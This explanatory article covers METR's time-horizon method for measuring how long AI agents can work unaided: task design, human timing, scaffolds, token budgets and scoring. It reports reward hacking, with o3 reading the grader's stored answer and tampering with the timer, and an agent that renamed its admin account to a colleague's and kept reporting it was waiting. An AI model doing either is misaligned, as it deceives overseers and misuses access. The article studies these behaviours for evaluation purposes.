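# Long-horizon capability monitoring for frontier AI: measuring what models can do over extended tasks

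## What a time horizon measures and why evaluators use it

Long-horizon capability monitoring means measuring how long and how difficult a task an AI system can finish without human help, and tracking how that changes from one model to the next. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated that the leading models at the time had time horizons of around 50 minutes.

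The figure has since grown to about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information on recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

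### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model by itself only produces text. To do a job on a computer, it needs a scaffold (some authors write "harness"), software that supplies the model's tools and runs a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes tracking state and scheduling checks and recovery among the scaffold's functions. A test result therefore measures the model and scaffold together, not the model alone.

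Long tasks go wrong in ways that short ones do not, because a model can have the skills for every step and still fail in how it connects them. Wang and colleagues retell one such failure from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited. It reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

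To see how common this is, the same researchers had an AI model read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and mark where the fault first entered. The median entry point was 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because the annotating model had only medium confidence in more than half of its records. But they fit the observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the paper, that agents seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skill or knowledge for single steps.

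Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents can sometimes recover, and Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with gains in reasoning and tool use.

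An ordinary benchmark measures little of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually the percentage a model gets right. Many older benchmarks consist of short knowledge questions, and a model can do very well on them but be useless for an afternoon's unsupervised work. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, Rein, a co-author of the paper, described models that could answer International Math Olympiad questions but often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight.

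The percentage also has no meaning outside its own test. A score of 60% on one benchmark and 60% on another may reflect quite different abilities, and some benchmark designers keep only the questions that the best models at the time get wrong, which lowers the initial scores. Scores then rise until the models pass nearly everything and the test no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation. Without a shared scale, which Rein called a Y-axis, anyone who wanted to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025 had to compare the difficulty of the benchmarks by eye.

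### Human time as the scale

Human completion time can serve as a common scale for tasks because it applies to both a three-second question and a month-long project. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% chance of success, and in the original data it was roughly a fifth as long. A level such as 99% would be closer to the reliability many employers want. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, explains that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

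The shortest tasks in the 2025 set include a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The target is thirty times the original speed with no loss of function. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could be economically valuable projects on their own take about an hour.

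The longest tasks in that first set took around 30 hours, or nearly four working days. Writing a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions, is a good example of work that takes several days or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) lists it among the very well-specified software projects that would take a person many weeks or months and that agents had already carried out, though not perfectly. The agents did better on such projects than a naive reading of their measured time horizons would have suggested.

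Time may not be a good stand-in for difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein on AXRP, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wanted to factor out expertise. Plenty of benchmarks already measure how few people can answer a question. The time a suitably trained person needs may better reflect the number of actions a task requires, and therefore agency, though Rein called this speculative. METR's measure also doesn't fully factor out expertise, since one of its long tasks, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on specialist knowledge than on a long chain of actions.

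The evidence mostly supports measuring tasks by how long they take humans. METR found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds on METR's own tasks. There is at least one exception. A note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs with money values attached. Price should track engineers' hours fairly well, and the author did not know why there was no correlation.

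A longer time horizon indicates a more capable model, but equal multiples of human time do not represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

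### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though many people read it as the time the agent can run. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions. It often writes in one attempt what a programmer would write, run and revise. A long running time can even be a sign of failure, and Wang and colleagues observe that repeated mistakes can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A large volume of output does not make a task demanding either. Runs of one simulated vending business exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the decisions in them stay simple.

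A model's time horizon varies with the kind of work, so one figure doesn't cover all tasks of a given length. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied its method elsewhere, the horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR's note puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

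Even within software, a model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled professionals who are new to the project, such as recent hires or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore complete a job that takes a newcomer a full day but a maintainer only half an hour to an hour and a half. The test tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack.

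METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts, so many small tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could take one each and finish within the hour. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few hidden facts can be split up in the same way. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

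A 50% success rate could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks at its time horizon, or that it has an even chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, falls between the two in METR's data. It had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

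A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a user can safely delegate every task shorter than two hours. The model is more likely to succeed at shorter tasks, but it will still fail some of them every time, and a user may not know in advance which ones. METR's note suggests that when reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, automation may not be worthwhile below a 98% success rate.

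### Who measures, and for what purpose

METR originated the measure and remains its main publisher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations, and METR (2026) moved its tests to Inspect with the second version of its task suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also tries models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The developers OpenAI and Google have also measured time horizons on work inside their own companies, and Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these horizons are far shorter than extrapolation from benchmarks would imply.

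Much of this effort goes into software because of the dangers evaluators worry about. Rein named software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research as the fields on which METR's most worrying scenarios depend. If agents can carry out research projects from start to finish, AI systems could speed up the development of their own successors, perhaps faster than anyone could check them. This has already begun to some degree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report from November 2026 that put the speed-up at Anthropic at roughly a factor of two.

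Cyberattacks are a concern for a related reason. Breaking into a defended network usually takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the last, and an attacker whose agent can complete them all doesn't need skilled people to do the work. Kwa and colleagues also mention AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. An agent that can't stay on task for more than ten minutes could hardly keep that up, whatever its aims. Developers have therefore tied some of their safeguards to measured levels of ability, known as capability thresholds.

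Measuring capability in this way differs from monitoring deployed agents. An evaluator sets fixed tasks and tries to get the model's best performance to find out what it could do, while someone monitoring deployed agents reads records of real work to find out what they did. If the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner had been taking a capability test, the evaluator would have recorded one failed task. Someone monitoring it would care more that it had renamed the account, because nobody had authorised that change to a shared system. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes risk assessments that use both kinds of evidence, combining capability evaluations with real-world impacts and information requested from the companies.

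Time horizons measure what a model can do. Short horizons are the most reassuring, because a developer whose model cannot complete a harmful task has less need to know whether it would try. As horizons lengthen, they provide less reassurance, and safety depends more on the people monitoring the agents at work.

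## Choosing the tasks and timing the people

The task suite behind METR's first time horizons, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1), combined 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks in TH1 | Human time | Content | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single small decisions in software work | The right option, word or number |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | A correct result, or a score above a set threshold |
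| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine learning research | The average score of people who worked for about 8 hours |

### The three collections

More than half of the tasks came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, any files the agent needs to start, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Many of these programs return only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR manually chose the score that counts as success. An agent can complete every task by typing commands and editing text, which suited the models of the time because they handled text much better than images.

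The 97 tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks. In one family, the tasks are to make crossword puzzles of various sizes, and a model that can make a small one is more likely to succeed at a larger one. METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight. METR wanted realistic work that somebody with a few years of professional experience could do, whereas many recent benchmarks are designed to be as hard as possible.

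RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and none has a natural finishing point because a better result is always possible. In one, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, are in the wrong order, and must recover as much of the model's performance as it can. In another, it must write the fastest program it can to compute running totals on a graphics chip. METR could not time people until they finished, so it gave them eight hours, told them to score as high as they could, and used the average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours as the passing mark for models. These people could use AI tools, so the mark may be higher than it would have been without them.

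METR wrote the third collection, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), because the other two were too hard for old models. GPT-3 failed every task in both, so METR could not place it on the scale. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), Megan Kinniment of METR described the consequences for an early graph, which used only HCAST tasks and a few models released within six months of one another. Its forecast for a year ahead ranged from 30 minutes to 2 years.

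A typical SWAA task lists four file names and asks which file is most likely to contain a password. Others ask which team should investigate an alert, or ask for a missing word of code. The writers produced 71 tasks without trying any model on them, so that they could not accidentally favour one, and then dropped those that more than one person had failed. SWAA is still the weakest of the three. Thomas Kwa of METR said in the same discussion that the AI model Claude wrote many of the tasks, and a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time on the multiple-choice ones. METR also had few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so horizons in that range are imprecise. GPT-4's horizon of around four minutes is at the edge of that range.

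### What makes a task usable

METR also paid outsiders to write tasks, through a programme it has since paused. Its *Introduction* to the programme offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task. Its guidelines for contributors, *Desiderata*, list what makes a task usable.

A task must be self-contained, meaning that everything the agent needs is in the instructions or the files, or is something a competent stranger would know or could look up. An earlier call for tasks, *Bounty*, described this stranger as a randomly selected engineer, paid $100 to $200 an hour, who knows the programming language but has never seen the project. The task should also be the same for every agent, so METR avoids live websites, which can change or shut down, and runs copies on the test machine where it can. Asking an agent to improve its own scaffold fails this requirement because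 each agent would start from different code. A better version asks every agent to improve the same copy of another agent's scaffold.

A program must be able to score the result of each task. A task can ask for a payment system, which a program can check with a fixed set of test payments, but not for "a video game that people can play", because a person would have to play every submission. Automatic scoring keeps testing cheap and consistent, but it also makes the tasks resemble the exercises on which developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and a program rewards its successes, so any task that a program can score could also be used for training. METR concedes in its limitations note that avoiding all overestimation would essentially mean building more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, and it considers this hard.

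Tasks should be designed so that an agent can't pass by guessing or cheating. An agent can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question in digital forensics, so METR would rather have it find a random string of ten characters. If the task is to write a program that classifies data, an agent that can see the test data could label it itself, so the scoring program should run the classifier on data the agent has never seen. These precautions don't always work. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions, including division, and METR found that models sometimes used them indirectly in ways the scoring program could not catch. METR judged that this cheating had little effect on the results.

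METR's definition of a task rules out work that several people could do in parallel, and its guidelines discourage long chains of unrelated steps. If an agent can do 95 of a task's 100 parts but gets stuck on an early one, it fails the whole task. When a later model manages that one part, the score jumps although little else has changed. METR therefore asks contributors to split a long task that has two clear stages, and to include at most one large hard step. This makes scores smoother but tasks less realistic, since many real projects are long chains of loosely connected steps.

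A task should also look harmless, because a safety-trained model may refuse to attack a website and the evaluator would not learn whether it could have. METR suggests instead asking the model to find and fix the weakness in a website that runs only on the test machine.

The last requirement is the hardest to guarantee. A model that saw the solution during training can repeat it without being able to do the work. Writing a Python interpreter (a program that runs Python code) is a poor task because Python's own interpreter is public, so METR would instead ask for an interpreter for a newly invented language. METR also keeps most of its tasks unpublished. Even so, in a count of 91 HCAST tasks that Kwa posted in reply to abstractapplic, only 32 were fully private, and 35 had solutions available online.

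This affects the overall trend less than one might expect. When abstractapplic kept only the private HCAST tasks and SWAA, the projected date at which models would complete month-long tasks became about half a year later, or two years later using only models since GPT-4o. Kwa's own check, which also kept RE-Bench, gave a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven, with much wider error bars. Memorised solutions could still distort the result for a single model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer that trained its model on similar material could raise the model's measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

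### From 170 tasks to 228

METR revised the suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new version (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. METR removed 15 tasks and added 73, all from HCAST, that had passed its quality checks since the first version. It also changed 53 tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both.

Most of the removals and changes corrected faults. Some descriptions were confusing, some scoring programs contained errors, and some tasks were easy to reward-hack, meaning that an agent could pass in a way the author had not intended. METR added tasks because models were succeeding at most of the old suite and it wanted more long tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the enlarged suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks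 each.

The same models got different results after the revision. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of this to the new task mix and to random variation between runs. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR considers the new suite better overall, but horizons from TH1 and TH1.1 do not measure quite the same thing.

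Both versions may also have a selection effect. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly writes tasks that current models cannot do but that future models may manage within a year or two. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but looking for what current models get wrong may produce tasks that are unusually hard for models.

### Timing a person

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. It recruits baseliners for their skills in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A METR recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, required no formal credentials. Applicants instead did a paid trial task that METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours.

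A baseliner then gets a task that suits their experience, with the same instructions and computer environment as the agent. For HCAST tasks, METR records the screen and sound so its staff can check for cheating. Baseliners may search the internet but may not use language models. They can take breaks whenever they like, and the clock stops during breaks. METR pays them for up to eight hours per task.

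The basic rate in the notice was $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Baseliners who completed a task got an extra $50 for every hour it took baseliners on average, and the fastest of them got a further $100 for each of those hours. On a task that took four hours on average, success earned an extra $200 and the fastest success an extra $600 in total. If nobody succeeded, METR divided the bonus equally. These terms reward people for working quickly, but they also affect when people give up.

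When the baseliner submits a result, the scoring program marks it the same way it marks an agent's. METR discards failures and any attempt that broke the rules, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Suppose four people try a task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after six hours. METR ignores the fourth attempt and calculates

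(1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.

The ordinary average of the three times would be 2 hours 20 minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because one very slow person affects it less, and because it predicts models' success better. Human times on the same task are roughly log-normal, which means they tend to differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than geometric means.

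SWAA needs a different procedure because the normal setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, far too much for a two-second task. METR employees did these baselines in a purpose-built web application. The clock started after they read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Three or four people attempted each task.

### When nobody succeeds

When a task has no successful baselines, or too few for METR to trust, a staff member or another expert estimates its length. The estimate may draw on a trial run under looser conditions, such as one done to check that the task works, or on similar tasks that people completed. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks in TH1.1.

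METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated times.

The HCAST contributor abstractapplic has described how METR made one of these estimates. Nobody had completed a baseline of abstractapplic's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. Abstractapplic vouches for the tester's honesty but objects to the incentive, and adds that METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

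In the same post, abstractapplic removed every estimated task from the 2025 data and found that the trend hardly changed. This may be because the estimated tasks were too hard for any model to pass, so their exact length made little difference. The result is a weaker defence of the estimates now, because Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR has few measured times in that range. A model's horizon there depends heavily on whether a task that METR lists as 16 hours would take people 10 or 30.

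### How human times can mislead

Baselines time people who are new to a project, and they can be very slow. When METR compared contractors with the maintainers of its own code, one task was to add simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93. No model succeeded in about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but is less so for one that takes an hour and a half. METR found that contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well, while maintainers' times did not. The contractors and models still had different difficulties, since contractors often had to learn what a tool was, while the models knew the tools and struggled with the larger context of the project.

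Part of the measured time is overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may contain only five minutes of actual work. This could partly explain Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

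Unfamiliarity makes tasks look longer, but METR's baseliners are also probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still, as METR notes, so a task has no single correct human time.

A more serious problem is the treatment of failures. For the HCAST tasks in TH1, METR used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts. It has a reasonable argument for ignoring the rest, which is that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise. The pay also encouraged baseliners to guess or give up early when they were making little progress, because they could expect to earn more on another task. Baseliners could spend up to eight hours on a task, but if METR counted every failure and calculated their time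 horizon as it does for models, the result would be only about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low.

But some failures happen because the task is hard, and dropping those makes the task look shorter than it is. In the example above, the fourth person's attempt is evidence that the task can take more than six hours. Even if that person had finished at exactly six hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be about 2 hours 38 minutes, roughly 30% more than METR's figure. Survival analysis can use such partial information. It is standard in medicine, where a study often ends before every patient has recovered or died.

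The eight-hour limit adds to the effect. abstractapplic imagines one task that takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes from 1 to 100. If only people who finish within about eight hours count, the two tasks get almost the same estimated length. The effect is largest for the longest tasks, because often fewer than half of the attempts at them succeed.

People disagree about whether METR's times for long tasks are, on balance, too short or too long. METR thinks they may be too short, and that it may therefore be underestimating how fast models improve. abstractapplic agrees that the measured times are somewhat too short but suspects that the expert estimates, which are mostly for the hardest tasks, are too long. That would make progress look faster than it is. Too few long tasks have measured times for the existing data to settle the question. METR also reports Tom Cunningham,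 a member of its staff, as saying that a systematic error in the long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tests how much these errors matter. METR's calculation treats the length of each task as known exactly. The reanalysis instead allows for the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesswork in the expert estimates, and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

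Counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is modest compared with their existing width. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in TH1.1 already ran from about 3 hours to 12. A systematic error could matter more. If METR's baseliners as a group were off by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

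The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes 40% longer than METR thinks, every model's horizon is 40% longer too, and the time between doublings stays the same. Failures are more common on long tasks, so the correction varies modestly with task length, but the tasks range so widely in length that this variation has little effect. METR had made the same argument in January, noting that the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

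ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would be a sensible way to get more successes. Stronger baseliners finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. The horizons of recent models would then be underestimated by more than those of older models, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this, which would show which baseliner attempted which task.

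More baselines would help with most of these problems, but they are expensive. The 2025 paper used over 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. In May 2025, Kwa put the cost of baselining at more than $150,000, excluding software and bounties for task writers, and said METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Long tasks cost the most to time. The contributor guidelines set a preferred length of six to eight hours and an absolute limit of about 40, which helps explain why very long tasks were scarce before METR's next suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), in November 2026. At the advertised rate of $100 an hour, four people each spending 40 hours on one task would cost $16,000 before bonuses, and some of them would probably fail.

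## Running the model and scoring its attempts

Once METR has a set of timed tasks, it typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model on them. The runs could finish in about a day. The rest of the time goes into setting up the model, fixing whatever breaks, and checking how the model got its scores.

### From access to a published figure

METR says it first gets access to the model and learns how it behaves. An unreleased model needs access controls, and its interface may have quirks to debug. For a model that anyone can download, METR has to find a provider that runs it correctly and doesn't store the text, because many of the tasks are private.

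The next stage is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then scores the model on a larger, separate test set. If METR adjusted the scaffold on the tasks it scored, the result would partly reflect its own work on those tasks.

The agent makes six independent attempts at each test task, about 1,000 runs in all. Each attempt has token and time limits. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens. METR then fits the curve that gives the time horizon.

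According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model in development) on 4 November 2025 and a second one on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second checkpoint was final, and a day later that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected nearly all of its reported results after that warning, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and published the measurement on 19 November.

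METR published a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It also estimated the horizon under other choices.

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As published | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count 14 cheating runs as successes | about 3 h 48 min |
| Do both | about 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks | under 1 h |

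METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. Some tasks assumed tools that the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR calls reviewing only failures highly biased, because it can raise a score but never lower it. Leaving out the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

### The choice of scaffold

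METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is little more than the basic loop of action and result. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 perform better with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, scaffolds that each company has tuned for its own models. It found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

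One likely reason is that people usually use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to accept it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

The scaffold can matter far more on other tests. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles: 62.7% with a standard scaffold that favours no developer, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. The lower score is better for comparing models, because they are all tested under the same conditions, but the higher one is more useful for judging what a determined user could do with the model, since that user could also build a special scaffold.

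Scaffolds also affect how many tokens a run uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that switching scaffolds changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while the same model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points. Two scaffolds can therefore look equally good on short tasks, but the one that uses more tokens will reach a fixed token limit much sooner on long tasks.

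### Token budgets and under-elicitation

A low token limit hurts results on long tasks most. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as a power of the human time:

tokens ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

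When UK AISI raised the token limit on the same cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the leading models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher limit also made their progress over the past year look about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. On software benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

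METR found much smaller effects in models from 2025. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code started with 8 million, and its preliminary horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled that. Token limits therefore probably didn't badly distort METR's figures for those models. The results are weaker evidence about 2026 models. In an earlier study of cyber tasks, UK AISI found that extra tokens had rarely helped until November 2025, but that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

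Larger token budgets quickly become expensive. At 32 million tokens per attempt, 1,000 attempts could use 32 billion tokens, although short tasks need only a small fraction of their budget. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

An evaluator can tell whether the token budget was too small by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. METR does this without rerunning the model, by counting every attempt that hadn't finished by a given number of tokens as a failure at that point. If the curve levels off well before the limit, more tokens would probably have added little. If it is still rising at the limit, the model was under-elicited and the published score is only a lower bound. A sudden jump at the end occurs because the scaffold prompts agents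 that are nearly out of tokens to submit their work, and some then hand in whatever they have.

Under-elicitation can have other causes, which are best found by reading the transcripts of failed runs. An agent may understand a task but issue commands in the wrong format, or stop early because it expects a user to reply. When evaluators could fix a failure, METR (2024) let them correct the fault and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. METR also asked them to explain in writing every run that still counted as a failure, so that an outsider could check the explanation against the transcript.

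### Repeated attempts

METR repeats each task to estimate the success rate more precisely. The agent's score on a task is the share of runs in which it succeeds, not its best attempt, so two successes in six runs give a score of one third. The number of runs has varied. METR's current procedure uses six per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes around eight.

Some evaluators instead report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI did this for simulated cyberattacks in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report it published with the model. It made 30 attempts at each scenario and reported the chance of at least one success in 12, a measure known as pass@12. An agent with a 1 in 30 chance on each independent attempt has a

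1 − (29/30)^12 ≈ 33%

chance of succeeding at least once in 12. The difference matters for rare abilities. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, ChatGPT agent, solved one of the scenarios once in 30 attempts, after failing all 16 attempts in a previous round. With a true success rate of 1 in 30, the chance of 16 straight failures is about 58%.

The better measure depends on how someone would use the model. An attacker who can immediately tell whether a break-in worked can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Someone who delegates a financial analysis may have no easy way to pick the one correct answer out of 12.

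A fixed budget can also go into one long attempt or several short ones. The short attempts give the agent more fresh starts, while the long one leaves it time to explore and correct its mistakes. If a task needs 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million each will all fail.

### Reward hacking

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example of reward hacking in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer to check o3's work. o3's program found and returned that answer and interfered with the timer, so it appeared both correct and almost infinitely fast.

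METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks, and in one of those tasks o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. Task length may not be the main cause, because on RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. METR also suggests that the tasks' difficulty or a different scaffold could explain the gap.

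A few hacked runs can change a time horizon considerably. METR confirmed 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 4% of the model's HCAST and RE-Bench runs, and marking them as failures lowered its time horizon by more than a quarter.

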